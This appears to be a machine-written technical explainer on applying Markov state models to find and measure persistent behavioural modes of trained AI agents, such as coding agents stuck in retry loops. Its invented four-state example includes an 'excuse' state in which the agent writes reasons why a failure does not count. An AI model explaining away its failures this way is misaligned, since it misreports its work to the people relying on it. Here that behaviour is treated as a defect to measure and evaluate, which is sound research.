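# Finding persistent behavioural modes of trained AI agents with Markov state models

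## Trained agents as random processes, and what a persistent mode is

A trained agent is a computer program that acts step by step, using a machine-learning model to choose its actions. Examples include a network that plays a video game and a language model that edits code, runs the tests, reads the errors and edits again. Such agents sometimes fall into a persistent *behavioural mode*, a way of behaving that they seldom leave. For example, a coding agent may rerun the same failing command for hundreds of turns. The number of steps the agent takes to leave a mode is the *escape time*.

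Markov state models (MSMs) are a statistical method for finding long-lived modes and estimating how long they last. A researcher sorts recorded steps into a manageable number of states, counts how often each state is followed by each other state, and converts the counts into a table of probabilities. Chemists and mathematicians developed the method for simulated molecules, which also stay in one shape for a long time before changing to another. It can use many short recordings to detect changes that take far longer than any single recording. To apply the method to an agent, a researcher must first treat the agent as a random process.

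### Policy, environment and harness together

Training produces an agent's *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The policy acts on an *environment*, such as a game or a computer's file system. A language-model agent also has a *harness*, which *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines as the external execution system around the model. The harness assembles the text the model receives, runs the tools, stores the results and ends the run.

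Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Policy Distillation*, write this loop out. Just before each call to the model, the whole system is in some state $s$. The harness turns $s$ into a text $\Omega(s)$. The model draws an action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid \Omega(s))$. Harness and environment carry the action out, and the system lands in a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$. Adding up over all the actions that could lead from $s$ to $s'$ gives one number for the move:

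$$P(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \Omega(s))\, T(s' \mid s, a)$$

*Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior* (Schüler, Seabrook and Wiskott, 2025) gives the same formula for ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward), where the policy takes the state itself as input. The left-hand side no longer contains the action, so the formula describes a single random process, the *agent process*. The recorded sequence of its steps in one run is a *trajectory*.

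So a mode is a property of the whole process. Changing a tool's time limit, or the rule that trims old messages, changes $P$ even if the network's weights stay the same, and the agent may gain or lose a mode as a result. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) accordingly defines a coding agent mathematically with the language model, the tools and the runtime settings held fixed. The remaining randomness comes from the model's sampling, and sometimes from tools whose output depends on a random seed.

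### What the state has to contain

The formula assumes the *Markov property*, which means that the next state depends only on the present state, not on how the process reached it. Whether this property holds depends on what the state includes.

Some game-playing policies have few enough states to list them all. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained policies to walk to a goal square on an 8 × 8 grid. For a fixed goal the state is just the agent's square, so there are 64 states, and Dash followed the policy from each one. Neither the grid nor the policy under test had any randomness, so every start leads to the goal, to a wrong square where the policy stands still, or into a loop, and the outcome can be found without estimation. A cut-off can still make a test result differ from the eventual outcome. Dash stopped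 the runs after 16 moves, so a start from which the policy would reach the goal on move 17 would count as a failure.

A language model on its own also has, in principle, a finite number of states. It draws each next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text in its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once, so that text is its state. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) prove in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that a model with $T$ possible tokens and a window of $K$ tokens is a Markov chain on about $T^K$ states. A toy model with two tokens and a window of three has 14 states. For GPT-3, a 2020 model with a small window by current standards, they estimate about $10^{9632}$ possible moves between states.

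When a model has tools, even the full context window is not enough to describe the agent's state. A coding agent deletes files and installs packages, and Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that editing the transcript does not undo these changes. Their system for rewinding agents has to restore the files on disk and the memory of the running programs together, because restoring only one leaves the two inconsistent. Zhu and colleagues also include the harness's bookkeeping, which covers permissions, scheduling, outstanding obligations and the remaining budget. An agent may also keep notes between sessions, or post to a website where other people reply.

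Two runs with the same transcript can have different futures, for example if a background server has crashed in only one of them. The complete state of a language-model agent has the Markov property almost by construction, but nobody records the complete state. Any coarser description, such as the transcript, may lack the property, and this causes most of the difficulty with agents.

### A coding agent with four states

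An invented example illustrates the method with few enough numbers that the reader can check them all. A coding agent works through an endless queue of tickets, taking four kinds of steps. In *plan* it works out what to do, and in *act* it changes the code. In *retry* it reruns a command that has already failed, and in *excuse* it writes a reason why the failure does not count. Each row of the table gives the probabilities for the next step.

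| From | to plan | to act | to retry | to excuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plan | 0.5 | 0.4995 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| act | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| retry | 0.002 | 0 | 0.598 | 0.4 |
| excuse | 0 | 0.002 | 0.4 | 0.598 |

This is a *transition matrix*. Its entries are the probabilities of moving between states in one *lag time*, a number of steps the researcher chooses. Here the lag time is one step.

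The agent switches between plan and act about every other step. From either state, it has a 0.0005 chance per step of moving to retry or excuse, so the move takes 2,000 steps on average. It then switches between retry and excuse, leaving the pair with probability 0.002 per step, or after 500 steps on average. Informally, a *metastable set* is a group of states that the process explores quickly and leaves slowly, and a behavioural mode is such a set described by what the agent does in it. {plan, act} is also a mode, and it lasts longer than {retry, excuse}, so a persistent mode is not necessarily a defect.

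Let $x$ be the long-run share of steps that the agent spends stuck in {retry, excuse}. In the long run the agent must enter the pair as often as it leaves, so $(1-x) \times 0.0005 = x \times 0.002$ and $x = 0.2$. The full long-run distribution is 40% plan, 40% act, 10% retry and 10% excuse, wherever the agent started. Every state keeps a share because the agent can get from any state to any other. If there were one trap that the agent could enter but never leave, it would eventually spend all its time there, and with two separate traps the long-run distribution could depend on where it started. Schüler and colleagues give the example of rooms that an agent can enter but not exit. A coding agent that finishes its task and stops is also in a trap, which is why the agent here has an endless queue of tasks.

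The *eigenvalues* of the matrix determine how fast the process approaches its long-run distribution. The difference between any starting distribution and the long-run one is a mix of patterns, and each step multiplies every pattern by a fixed factor, its eigenvalue. This matrix has the eigenvalues 1, 0.9975, 0.198 and 0.0005. The eigenvalue 1 belongs to the long-run distribution, which does not change. The eigenvalues 0.198 and 0.0005 belong to differences inside the pairs (planning versus acting, retrying versus excusing), which vanish within a few steps. The eigenvalue 0.9975 belongs to the imbalance between the pairs, which shrinks by 0.25% per step.

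To turn an eigenvalue $\lambda$ at lag $\tau$ into a duration, one computes the *implied timescale* $-\tau/\ln|\lambda|$. For 0.9975 that is about 400 steps, for 0.198 less than one. The wide space between them is the *spectral gap*, and it separates the slow change between modes from everything else. (The 400 is shorter than the escape time of 500 because traffic in both directions evens out the imbalance.)

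### Why short tests mislead

Suppose a tester runs this agent for 50 steps, starting from plan or act. The chance that the run never enters {retry, excuse} is $0.9995^{50}$, or 97.5%, so only 2.5% of such runs enter it. Averaged over all runs, the agent spends 1.2% of its steps in those two states, compared with 20% over the long term. A tester who does twenty runs has a 61% chance of seeing neither state. If a run does get stuck, it will usually end while the agent is still stuck, so the tester can't tell from that run alone whether the agent would have been stuck for 60 steps or 6,000.

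The short test's figure of 1.2% is correct if every job ends after 50 steps and the next begins afresh. It is too low for long jobs, where the average over 2,000 steps is already 16%.

The toy language model of Zekri and colleagues has the same problem with slow changes, and its severity depends on the temperature, which sets how random the model's choices are. With the same trained weights, the model reached its long-run distribution in about 30 steps at temperature 2 and about 300 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, it had not reached it after a million steps.

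One remedy is to run the agent for tens of thousands of steps. An easier one is to start some of the short runs inside the stuck pair. Of a thousand 50-step runs that begin in retry, about 95 will leave the pair, so the chance of leaving is near 0.002 per step. A thousand runs that begin in plan will give about 25 entries, so the chance of entering is near 0.0005 per step. With these two rates, the balance equation gives a long-run share of 20% of the time in the pair, though no run lasted more than 50 steps. This estimate relies heavily on the Markov property, because it works only if the agent follows the same transition probabilities after step 50 as before it.

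It also requires a way to start an agent from a point where it is already in trouble. This is feasible for software agents. Gunsilius and colleagues base their whole method on resetting and replaying a coding agent, and the system of Dong and colleagues restores an agent's files and running programs to an earlier point in about two milliseconds.

### From molecules to simulated traders

Chemists met this problem first, in molecular dynamics simulations, which compute the motion of every atom in a protein in tiny time steps. The interesting events, such as folding or the release of a drug, are rare. Noé (2018), in *Machine Learning for Molecular Dynamics on Long Timescales*, reports that the fastest special-purpose computer of the time could simulate around 50 microseconds of a protein's motion per day, while two tightly bound proteins can take over an hour to separate. Noé estimates that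 simulating one such event would take a century, but the two figures imply closer to 200,000 years. *Modeling Conformational Ensembles of Slow Functional Motions in Pin1-WW* argues that most of a single long simulation is wasted waiting for rare events, and recommends running many parallel simulations from several long-lived states, then combining the simulations in an MSM.

Noé and Rosta (2019), in *Special Topic*, begin their list of key papers with Schütte and colleagues in 1999. Two decades on, MSMs are a standard tool for studying simulated biomolecules. Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *LiveCoMS Roundtable*, collected the views of leading developers without offering a consensus, and they note that researchers still propose extending the memoryless model or abandoning it.

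Molecules are an easy case. The teaching slides *Markov State Models*, by Prinz and Olsson, list the properties that the theory takes from physics. The simulation is Markovian in its full state space, and it can get from any region to any other. It is also *reversible*, which means that in the long run it makes each transition as often in one direction as in the other. The four-state agent has all these properties because its inventor chose the numbers. For a real agent, only the Markov property is guaranteed, and only for the agent's complete state, which nobody records.

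In *Constructing Markov State Models of Reduced Complexity from Agent-Based Simulation Data*, Hallier and Hartmann (2016) applied the method, previously used on molecules, to simulated economic agents. Eleven traders each use silver or gold as money, and two traders benefit from trading only if they use the same metal. At each step, one trader chooses again, picking the best reply to the others' choices with probability 0.7 and picking at random otherwise. The population stays nearly all-silver or all-gold for long stretches and occasionally flips. Hallier and Hartmann reduced the twelve possible population states to two, "mostly silver" and "mostly gold", and found that the probability of switching between them was 0.0011 per step, or about once every 900 steps. They interpreted the two long-lived states as conventions.

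That is close to a behavioural mode, though these traders follow hand-written rules and have learned nothing. Hallier and Hartmann also warn that their construction relies on reversibility, which holds in their small game but is hard to guarantee in agent-based models generally. The suggestion to treat trained agents similarly is recent. *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* (2026), a paper about animals, suggests that it may be fruitful to study capable artificial agents as one studies animals, using a Markov model of their behaviour. It adds that the state would have to include information about earlier actions.

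### Stuck behaviour and stuck training

Machine-learning researchers also use the word "metastability" to describe training. A reinforcement-learning algorithm gradually adjusts a policy's parameters to raise its reward, and it can stay for a long time at a setting that is better than everything nearby but poor overall. *On the Sample Complexity and Metastability of Heavy-tailed Policy Search* (Bedi, Parayil and colleagues, 2021) studies how long the algorithm takes to leave such a setting. In one test case, a car sits between two hills, with a goal worth 10 points on one side and a goal worth 500 on the other. If the car explores too little, training settles on the 10 points. The paper shows that the time needed to leave a poor setting grows only polynomially with the width of the peak around it for policies that occasionally take extreme actions, but exponentially for policies that take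 less extreme actions.

Getting stuck in training and getting stuck in a behavioural mode are mathematically related, since both involve a random process that takes a long time to leave a region. In training, the parameter vector changes, and each step is one update. The parameters are fixed in a behavioural mode, where each step is one action of the trained agent. Either can occur without the other. A car policy that training left at the small goal may drive there promptly every time, without getting stuck along the way. A well-trained coding agent may still spend 500 steps rerunning a broken test. A poor training result calls for more training or a different kind, whereas a limit on retries in the harness might be enough to end the loop. The two mix only when an agent keeps learning while it works, because its transition probabilities then drift from step to step and no single matrix describes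 it.

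## How metastability is defined and measured

A researcher who applies the informal definition of a metastable set to an agent needs criteria for exploring quickly and leaving slowly. Mathematicians base these criteria on escape times, the probabilities of reaching one state before another, or eigenvalues. All three approaches identify {plan, act} and {retry, excuse} as metastable sets of the four-state coding agent. For other processes, they can identify different sets, and the numbers they produce are easy to confuse.

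### Escape times

*Detecting Metastable Basins in High Dimensions via Marginal Trajectory Distribution Discrimination* (Jones-McCormick, 2026) gives the most direct definition. It divides all the states into separate *wells*, each containing a smaller *core*, and chooses a time limit $T$ and a small probability $\delta$. The division is acceptable if a run that starts anywhere in a core has probability at most $\delta$ of leaving the surrounding well within time $T$.

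With $T = 50$ steps and $\delta = 0.1$, both pairs of states pass, because the four-state agent leaves {retry, excuse} within 50 steps with probability 9.5% and {plan, act} with probability 2.5%. With $T = 500$, the probability of leaving {retry, excuse} is 63% and the pair fails. A retry loop is therefore a mode on the timescale of a 50-step job, but only a passing phase in a job of 50,000 steps.

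A well's core is defined separately because an agent may be more likely to leave from some states in the well than from others. A coding agent that has rerun a command once could easily be about to fix the problem, while one that has rerun it twenty times probably isn't. A researcher might put both situations in the same well but only the second in its core. The distinction isn't needed for the four-state agent, because it is equally likely to leave the well from retry and from excuse.

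Slow escape is not enough on its own. The set of all states would pass the test, because the agent never leaves it. Jones-McCormick therefore adds a mixing condition. Among the runs that are still inside the well after some time $t^*$, shorter than $T$, the distribution over states must be close to one fixed distribution, whichever core state the runs started from. The stuck pair meets this condition easily. Of the runs that start in retry and stay in the pair, 60% are in retry after one step and 50.4% after three, so they have almost forgotten where they began. (Jones-McCormick uses this forgetting to find modes with a classifier, a method for modes that the agent rarely enters or leaves.)

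### The quasi-stationary distribution

The fixed distribution in the mixing condition is the *quasi-stationary distribution* of the set. *Jump Markov models and transition state theory* (2016) defines it for a set $A$ as the limit

$$\nu(x) = \lim_{t \to \infty} P(X_t = x \mid \text{the process has not left } A \text{ by time } t)$$

where $X_t$ is the state at time $t$. On this account a set is metastable if the process typically takes much longer to leave than to settle into $\nu$.

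For a small chain, one can compute $\nu$ by deleting the rows and columns of every state outside the set. For the stuck pair this leaves

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.598 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.598 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row now sums to 0.998, and the remaining 0.002 is the chance of leaving per step. The largest eigenvalue, $\theta = 0.998$, is the fraction of runs that stay from one step to the next. Its left eigenvector, scaled to sum to 1, is $\nu$, which here has entries of 0.5 for retry and 0.5 for excuse.

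A run that starts from $\nu$ is still in the set after $n$ steps with probability exactly $\theta^n$, so its mean escape time is $1/(1-\theta) = 500$ steps. In continuous time, the escape time is exponentially distributed. *Two mathematical tools to analyze metastable stochastic processes* (2012) gives this result for a randomly moving particle in a well, and also shows that the exit time is independent of the exit place. So how long the coding agent stays stuck doesn't help predict whether it leaves by planning or by acting.

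With escape times of this kind, half of the stuck episodes end within about 346 steps, and a tenth last more than 1,150. The escape times are also memoryless, so an agent that has been stuck for 1,000 steps still needs another 500 on average, the same as one that has just got stuck. A real retry loop may well behave differently. For example, if every failed command in the transcript made the model more likely to try the same command again, the chance of leaving would fall as the episode went on, and the states "retry" and "excuse" would be too coarse to describe the agent as a Markov chain.

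The distribution inside a mode could also be defined as the long-run distribution of the whole process, restricted to the set. Bianchi and Gaudillière (2011) compare this distribution with $\nu$ in *Metastable states, quasi-stationary distributions and soft measures*, and see the exact exponential law as the main advantage of $\nu$. For the four-state agent, the two distributions coincide. They would differ slightly if the agent could leave only from retry, because runs at retry would keep dropping out and the remaining runs would be in excuse a little more often.

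All of this assumes that the researcher knows which set of states to watch. *Quasi-stationary distributions of non-absorbing Markov chains* (2024) notes that studying exits is useful only when one can associate the metastable state with a confined region of the state space. With a real agent, the researcher is often trying to find that region.

### Hitting probabilities

In *Metastability and Low Lying Spectra in Reversible Markov Chains*, Bovier, Eckhoff and colleagues define metastability using a few representative states, one for each mode, without first drawing boundaries between modes. From any state, the process must have probability at least $b$ of reaching some representative before it returns to where it started. From one representative, it must have probability at most $1/a$ of reaching any other given representative before it returns. The definition requires $1/a$ to be far smaller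 than $b$, so the process reaches a representative much more easily than it moves from one to another.

Let plan and retry be the representatives of the coding agent's two modes. The chance of reaching either representative before returning to the starting state is 0.5 from act and 0.4 from excuse. The chance of reaching the other representative before returning is only 0.001 from plan and 0.004 from retry. Even the larger of these last two chances is a hundred times smaller than the 0.4 from excuse. Plan and act would be a bad choice of representatives, because the agent goes from plan to act before returning to plan about half the time.

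The representatives then determine the boundaries. Bovier and colleagues assign each state to the representative that the process is most likely to reach first, so act is grouped with plan, and excuse with retry. The states assigned to a representative form its *valley*, or basin. Some states may belong to more than one valley, but the process spends very little time in them.

These probabilities also give the escape time. While the agent is stuck, it is at retry on every other step on average. Each visit to retry has a 0.004 chance of being the last one before the agent reaches plan, so the agent makes about 250 visits, which take about 500 steps. In general,

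$$\text{mean escape time from } x \approx \frac{\pi(\text{valley of } x)}{\pi(x)} \times \frac{1}{p_x}$$

where $\pi$ is the long-run distribution and $p_x$ is the chance of reaching a representative with a larger long-run probability before returning to $x$.

### Why metastable sets produce eigenvalues near 1

The spectral definition goes through the transition matrix as a whole. If a process has $k$ metastable sets, its matrix has $k$ eigenvalues near 1, followed by a gap. To see why, first cut the connections between the agent's two pairs of states:

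$$P_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The states are in the order plan, act, retry, excuse. An agent with this matrix stays in its pair for ever.

A vector assigns a number to each state. Multiplying it by the matrix replaces each state's number with the average of the numbers on the states the agent could be in one step later, weighted by the transition probabilities. If plan and act both have the number $u$, and retry and excuse both have $v$, this averaging changes nothing, so every nonzero vector $(u, u, v, v)$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. Since $u$ and $v$ can vary separately, the eigenvalue 1 occurs twice. For the same reason, it occurs $k$ times in a matrix with $k$ separate blocks. The other two eigenvalues of $P_0$, 0.2 and 0, describe differences within the pairs.

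Next, restore the weak connections. The new number on plan and act is $0.9995u + 0.0005v$, and on retry and excuse it is $0.998v + 0.002u$. If $u = v$, there is still no change, so one eigenvalue stays at exactly 1. Otherwise the difference $u - v$ shrinks at each step by the factor

$$1 - 0.0005 - 0.002 = 0.9975$$

This is the second eigenvalue, which has fallen from 1. Its eigenvector is $(1, 1, -4, -4)$, which is constant on each pair and has opposite signs on the two pairs. The other two eigenvalues have changed only slightly, from 0.2 and 0 to 0.198 and 0.0005.

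The general case works the same way, because small changes to a matrix cause small changes to its eigenvalues. With $k$ weakly connected blocks, one eigenvalue stays at 1 and $k - 1$ others drop slightly below it. A gap separates these $k$ eigenvalues from the rest as long as the process mixes quickly inside every block. The signs of the eigenvectors show which states belong together, and *Pseudo generators of spatial transfer operators* (2014) uses them as a heuristic for finding the best possible division into sets.

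*Theoretical restrictions on longest implicit timescales in Markov state models* (2017) works out how far the second eigenvalue drops when a researcher estimates the matrix from data. Let $N_{AB}$ be the number of observed steps from set $A$ to set $B$, and so on, with $N$ steps in total. Then, for an estimate that averages the counts in the two directions,

$$1 - \lambda_2 \approx \frac{(N_{AB} + N_{BA})\,N}{2\,N_{AA}\,N_{BB}}$$

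In a typical stretch of 10,000 steps, the coding agent takes 7,996 steps within {plan, act}, 1,996 within {retry, excuse}, and 4 in each direction between the two sets. The formula correctly gives 0.0025. But this result depends almost entirely on the eight crossings, and a run with five or twelve would have given a quite different value.

For reversible processes, a theorem in *Dynamical systems and complex networks* (Klus and Djurdjevac Conrad, 2024) gives the converse, from eigenvalues to sets. It bounds the probability that a process starting in a given set is in the same set one lag time later, summed over all the sets in a division. For a division into $m$ sets, this sum is at most $1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_m$, and it is close to this limit when the eigenvectors are nearly constant on each set.

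For {plan, act} and {retry, excuse}, the sum is $0.9995 + 0.998 = 1.9975$, which equals the limit. For the mistaken division into {plan, retry} and {act, excuse}, it is only 1.04. The theorem also rules out a third mode. With three sets, the sum is at most $1 + 0.9975 + 0.198 = 2.1955$, or 73% per set on average, so the agent would leave at least one of them within a few steps.

At longer lag times, this measure differs from the escape-time definition because it counts an agent that left the set and came back as if it had stayed. It also relies on reversibility to ensure that the eigenvalues are real, since otherwise they can be complex, which makes the grouping harder.

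### Relaxation time and escape time

The formula for the implied timescale, $t = -\tau/\ln|\lambda(\tau)|$, assumes that a pattern decays exponentially. If the pattern shrinks by the factor $|\lambda(\tau)|$ every $\tau$ steps, then $|\lambda(\tau)| = e^{-\tau/t}$, and solving for $t$ gives the formula. So $t$ is the number of steps the pattern takes to shrink to $1/e$, or about 37%, of its size. For the imbalance between the coding agent's two modes, $t$ is 400 steps.

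For a true Markov chain, the choice of lag time does not affect the timescale. The matrix for 100 steps is the one-step matrix raised to the 100th power, so its second eigenvalue is $0.9975^{100} = 0.779$, and the timescale is again 400. *Projected and Hidden Markov Models for calculating kinetics and metastable states* (2013) points out that the computed timescale does vary with the lag once a researcher has merged many detailed states into a few coarse ones. In that paper's molecular setting, and with plenty of data, the computed timescale is too short, and the error shrinks only slowly as the lag grows.

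The mean escape times are 500 steps from {retry, excuse} and 2,000 from {plan, act}, so 400 steps is not the time that the agent stays in either mode. But Bovier and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each mode except the most probable one has an eigenvalue $\lambda$ such that $1/(1-\lambda)$ is the mean time to reach a more probable mode. Under the same conditions, these eigenvalues stay separate from the fast part of the spectrum, and the escape times are exponentially distributed.

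The theorem assumes that the chain is reversible and has representative states as described above. Moves between representatives must be rare enough to outweigh the number of states. The escape times of different modes must differ by large factors, and one mode must have far more long-run probability than any other. The theorem applies to a sequence of ever larger chains in which these separations grow without limit, so it is an approximation for any particular chain. Bovier and colleagues note that if several modes have similar escape times, the corresponding eigenvalues no longer match single modes and have to be computed jointly.

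The coding agent is reversible, but its working mode has only four times the long-run probability of its stuck mode. The theorem's formula would put the second eigenvalue at $1 - 1/500 = 0.998$, when it is really 0.9975. The discrepancy comes from agents that escape and get stuck again. Imagine a thousand copies of the agent, all starting in retry. After 400 steps, about 449 copies have never left the stuck pair, but 494 are in it, because some 45 have left and returned. The escape time describes how fast the first number falls to zero. The implied timescale, which is a *relaxation time*, describes how fast the second falls to its long-run value of 200. With two modes, the rates add up:

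$$\frac{1}{400} = \frac{1}{500} + \frac{1}{2000}$$

If the agent got stuck much less often, the last term would become negligible and the relaxation time would approach 500.

Confusing relaxation time with escape time can make a harmful change look like an improvement. Suppose a new version of the harness raises the agent's probability of getting stuck from 0.0005 to 0.002 per step. The relaxation time falls from 400 steps to 250, but the escape time from the stuck mode is still 500 steps, and the agent now spends half of its time stuck instead of a fifth.

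Rosta and Fadhluddin, in their contribution to the roundtable of Zuckerman and colleagues, give a more extreme example with nine wells. They adjusted the depth of the wells, within a fixed limit, first to speed up overall relaxation and then to speed up one chosen transition. The best adjustment for relaxation made overall relaxation 1,308 times faster but slowed the chosen transition to 0.76 of its original speed. The best adjustment for the chosen transition made it 947 times faster. When a particular mode is of interest, it is therefore better to compute its escape time directly and use the implied timescales to count the slow processes.

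### Traps and attractors

An *absorbing* set is one that the process can never leave. It satisfies the escape-time definition with $\delta = 0$ for every time limit, and Jones-McCormick deliberately includes processes that break up into such sets. In short runs, an absorbing set looks the same as a mode with a one-in-a-million chance of exit per step. If {retry, excuse} were absorbing, the two largest eigenvalues would be 1 and 0.9995, and the second would give a timescale of 2,000 steps. In this case, the timescale would equal the escape time from {plan, act}, because no agent would return.

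An *attractor* is a set that a deterministic system approaches from nearby starting points and then stays in. The wrong squares and closed loops where some of Dash's grid-walking policies ended are attractors. Adding a little noise can turn an attractor into a metastable set. *Pseudo-Orbits, Stationary Measures and Metastability* (2012) proves a version of this for a class of deterministic maps with two separate parts. Without noise, the eigenvalue 1 occurs once for each part, but with small noise it occurs only once and a second real eigenvalue lies very close to it. Noise acts as the weak connection in the block-diagonal argument, although the paper's proof doesn't extend to three or more parts.

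For a language-model agent, the sampling temperature controls part of this noise. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so if the tools are also deterministic, a retry loop can be permanent. At a low positive temperature the agent may leave the same loop, but very rarely. Zekri and colleagues' toy model settles very slowly at low temperature, which is consistent with this. But some sampling settings remove unlikely tokens altogether, and if the way out of the loop starts with one of those tokens, the loop is permanent again.

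### Chain-of-thought reasoning as a metastable chain

*Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. Each state is a statement, such as a sentence or an equation. Easy steps, such as rearranging an equation, connect statements within a cluster. Hard steps, such as applying the right theorem, lead from one cluster to another and have a small probability proportional to $\varepsilon$.

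There are $K$ clusters of roughly $M$ statements each. Kim and colleagues assume that the chain mixes fast inside a cluster and visits its statements about equally often. Only a few statements in each cluster have a hard step leading out, and a typical problem requires on the order of $K$ hard steps. They also assume that, over long times, the chain can get from any cluster to any other without great difficulty. They don't assume reversibility because they consider it unrealistic for language. They therefore can't apply the theorem of Bovier and colleagues directly and have to analyse the weak connections themselves.

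They first prove that picking one statement from each cluster gives a set that satisfies the hitting-probability definition. They then show that the expected number of steps from the problem to the answer grows as $KM/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. The chain spends about $1/M$ of its time at a statement from which it can leave the cluster, and it leaves from there with probability about $\varepsilon$, so leaving a cluster takes about $M/\varepsilon$ steps. It has to do this about $K$ times.

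The remaining results are about shortening the wait. A search procedure can run several chains from one statement, long enough to map the cluster, and then record the steps that take them out of it. Training the model to take those steps more often reduces the expected wait in proportion to the increase, and hardly changes the model's behaviour within clusters. A smaller model that learns only the moves between clusters needs about $K$ steps.

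Kim and colleagues also consider a task whose answer depends on which steps were hard. They prove that a gradient-based learner with access only to the neighbourhood of a single reasoning path cannot learn this task in polynomial time, because some steps inside a cluster are just as improbable as the steps between clusters. A rare step in a transcript is therefore weak evidence of a change of mode, and one also has to look at where the process goes afterwards.

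These are mathematical results about a chain that Kim and colleagues defined and call a toy model. They did not measure escape times in real reasoning. Applying the results to a language model also requires assuming that it reads only its previous statement, whereas real models read everything they have written so far. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) used data from language models to investigate whether real reasoning has such clusters in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*. They recorded the internal activations of eight models, sentence by sentence, on seven benchmarks, and fitted a model that switches at random between regimes. They found four regimes in a simplified, 40-dimensional description that accounts for half of the variance in the activations.

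## Turning agent trajectories into states and transition probabilities

The example of the four-state coding agent started with a known transition matrix. For a real agent, researchers must estimate the matrix from recordings. *Machine Learning in Molecular Dynamics Simulations of Biomolecular Systems* (Kolloff and Olsson, 2022) lists four steps for molecules: choose features, reduce them to fewer dimensions, cluster the result and estimate the transition matrix. Agents require an earlier step, deciding what to record, because an agent's log contains only what somebody thought to save, while a molecular simulation can save the position of every atom.

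### Recording steps and choosing features

A convenient step is one call to the model together with the tool's response. For each step, the log should record the run's identifier, the input and output text, the tool and its arguments, the error code, and some facts about the environment. It should also record why each run ended. The definition of a step has to stay fixed because escape times are measured in steps, and 500 model calls take far longer than 500 tokens.

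*Features* are the numbers or labels that describe a step so it can be sorted. The simplest come from tool names and error codes. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) maps every tool call in a population of agents to an action state, such as reading, checking for updates or writing to memory. The TraceToChain study, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), can use the tool type, the error code and a retry flag. The flag adds a little history to the state by distinguishing the first run of a failing test from later ones, but the second and twentieth runs still look the same unless the researcher also counts consecutive failures. Tool features also can't separate planning from making excuses if the agent does both in plain text.

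A text embedding can often do that. It is a list of numbers that a model computes from a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. "The cause is probably the cache" and "this failure has nothing to do with my change" should get different embeddings. But embeddings also depend on subject matter, so the same excuse made about a payment system and about a game engine may have less similar embeddings than a plan and an excuse about the same ticket. An embedding also can't show whether an excuse is true.

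Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They can reflect things the agent has read but not mentioned. Researchers need access to the model's internals to record them. Activations contain no information about a change in the environment until the model reads about it.

Environment variables, such as the number of failing tests, the files changed since the last test and the state of background servers, can separate two runs with identical transcripts. However, they don't show whether an agent is about to try something new or repeat itself. For a coding agent, it therefore makes sense to combine environment variables with tool features, and to add embeddings for steps without a tool call. The researcher then has to rescale all of these features, because a thousand embedding coordinates can easily outweigh one error flag when distances are computed.

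### Sorting steps into microstates

If there are only a few tool labels, each can serve as a *microstate*, one of the small states into which the researcher sorts the steps. If the steps are described by numerical features, the researcher needs to cluster them into microstates. A common method, K-means, starts with $K$ centres, assigns each step to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its steps, and repeats the assignment and averaging until little changes.

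*VAMPnets for deep learning of molecular kinetics* (Mardt, Pasquali and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers typically use 100 to 1,000 microstates for molecules. Using that many takes a lot of data. An agent's log of 10,000 steps, divided into 1,000 microstates, gives each one ten visits on average. The study of agent populations leaves out states with fewer than 20 visits. Twenty visits is a reasonable minimum for finding an agent's usual next action, but far too few for finding rare exits. If the chance of leaving a mode is 0.002 per step, 96% of microstates with 20 visits will show no exit. Later merging the microstates into modes pools their counts.

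### Choosing a lag time and counting

Next, the researcher chooses the lag time $\tau$. With a longer lag, the influence of details that the microstates leave out has more time to fade. But short modes become harder to distinguish, and each run provides fewer transitions. A 50-step run provides none at a lag of 50 steps. Researchers usually try several lags and look for a range in which the implied timescales stay roughly constant.

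The count $c_{ij}(\tau)$ is the number of times a run was in microstate $i$ at some step and in $j$ exactly $\tau$ steps later. Trendelkamp-Schroer, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation and uncertainty of reversible Markov models*, recommend counting with a sliding window, which uses every available starting step. With 50 recorded steps and a lag of 10, the window gives 40 pairs, while taking only every tenth step would give four. The 40 pairs overlap, so they carry less information than 40 independent pairs, and treating them as independent makes the error bars too narrow. Trendelkamp-Schroer and colleagues call finding the right correction for a table of counts an open problem.

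To combine runs, one adds up their transition counts, leaving out any pair of states that joins the end of one run to the start of the next. The runs can start anywhere, including inside a suspected mode, because the estimate uses only what happened after each visit to a state.

### Runs that finish and runs that hit a limit

Finishing a run is a real transition, so the researcher should count it as a move to an extra state, "finished". Success and failure can have separate states if the difference matters. At a lag of 10, each of the run's last ten steps leads to "finished", because a finished run stays finished. If the harness restarts the agent, "finished" also needs a transition back to the start. In the study of agent populations, for example, a regular signal from the harness wakes agents that have stopped.

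A run that hits the tester's step limit is different, because nobody knows what it would have done next. The researcher counts its recorded pairs as usual and leaves out any pair that would reach past the limit. Treating the limit as an ending causes a large error. If a thousand 50-step runs of the four-state agent begin in retry, about 906 are still in one of the two stuck states at the limit. Recording these as exits would outnumber the 95 real exits by almost ten to one, and the estimated escape time would fall from 500 steps to under 50. Discarding every run that hit the limit is no better, because it removes most of the evidence about long stuck episodes.

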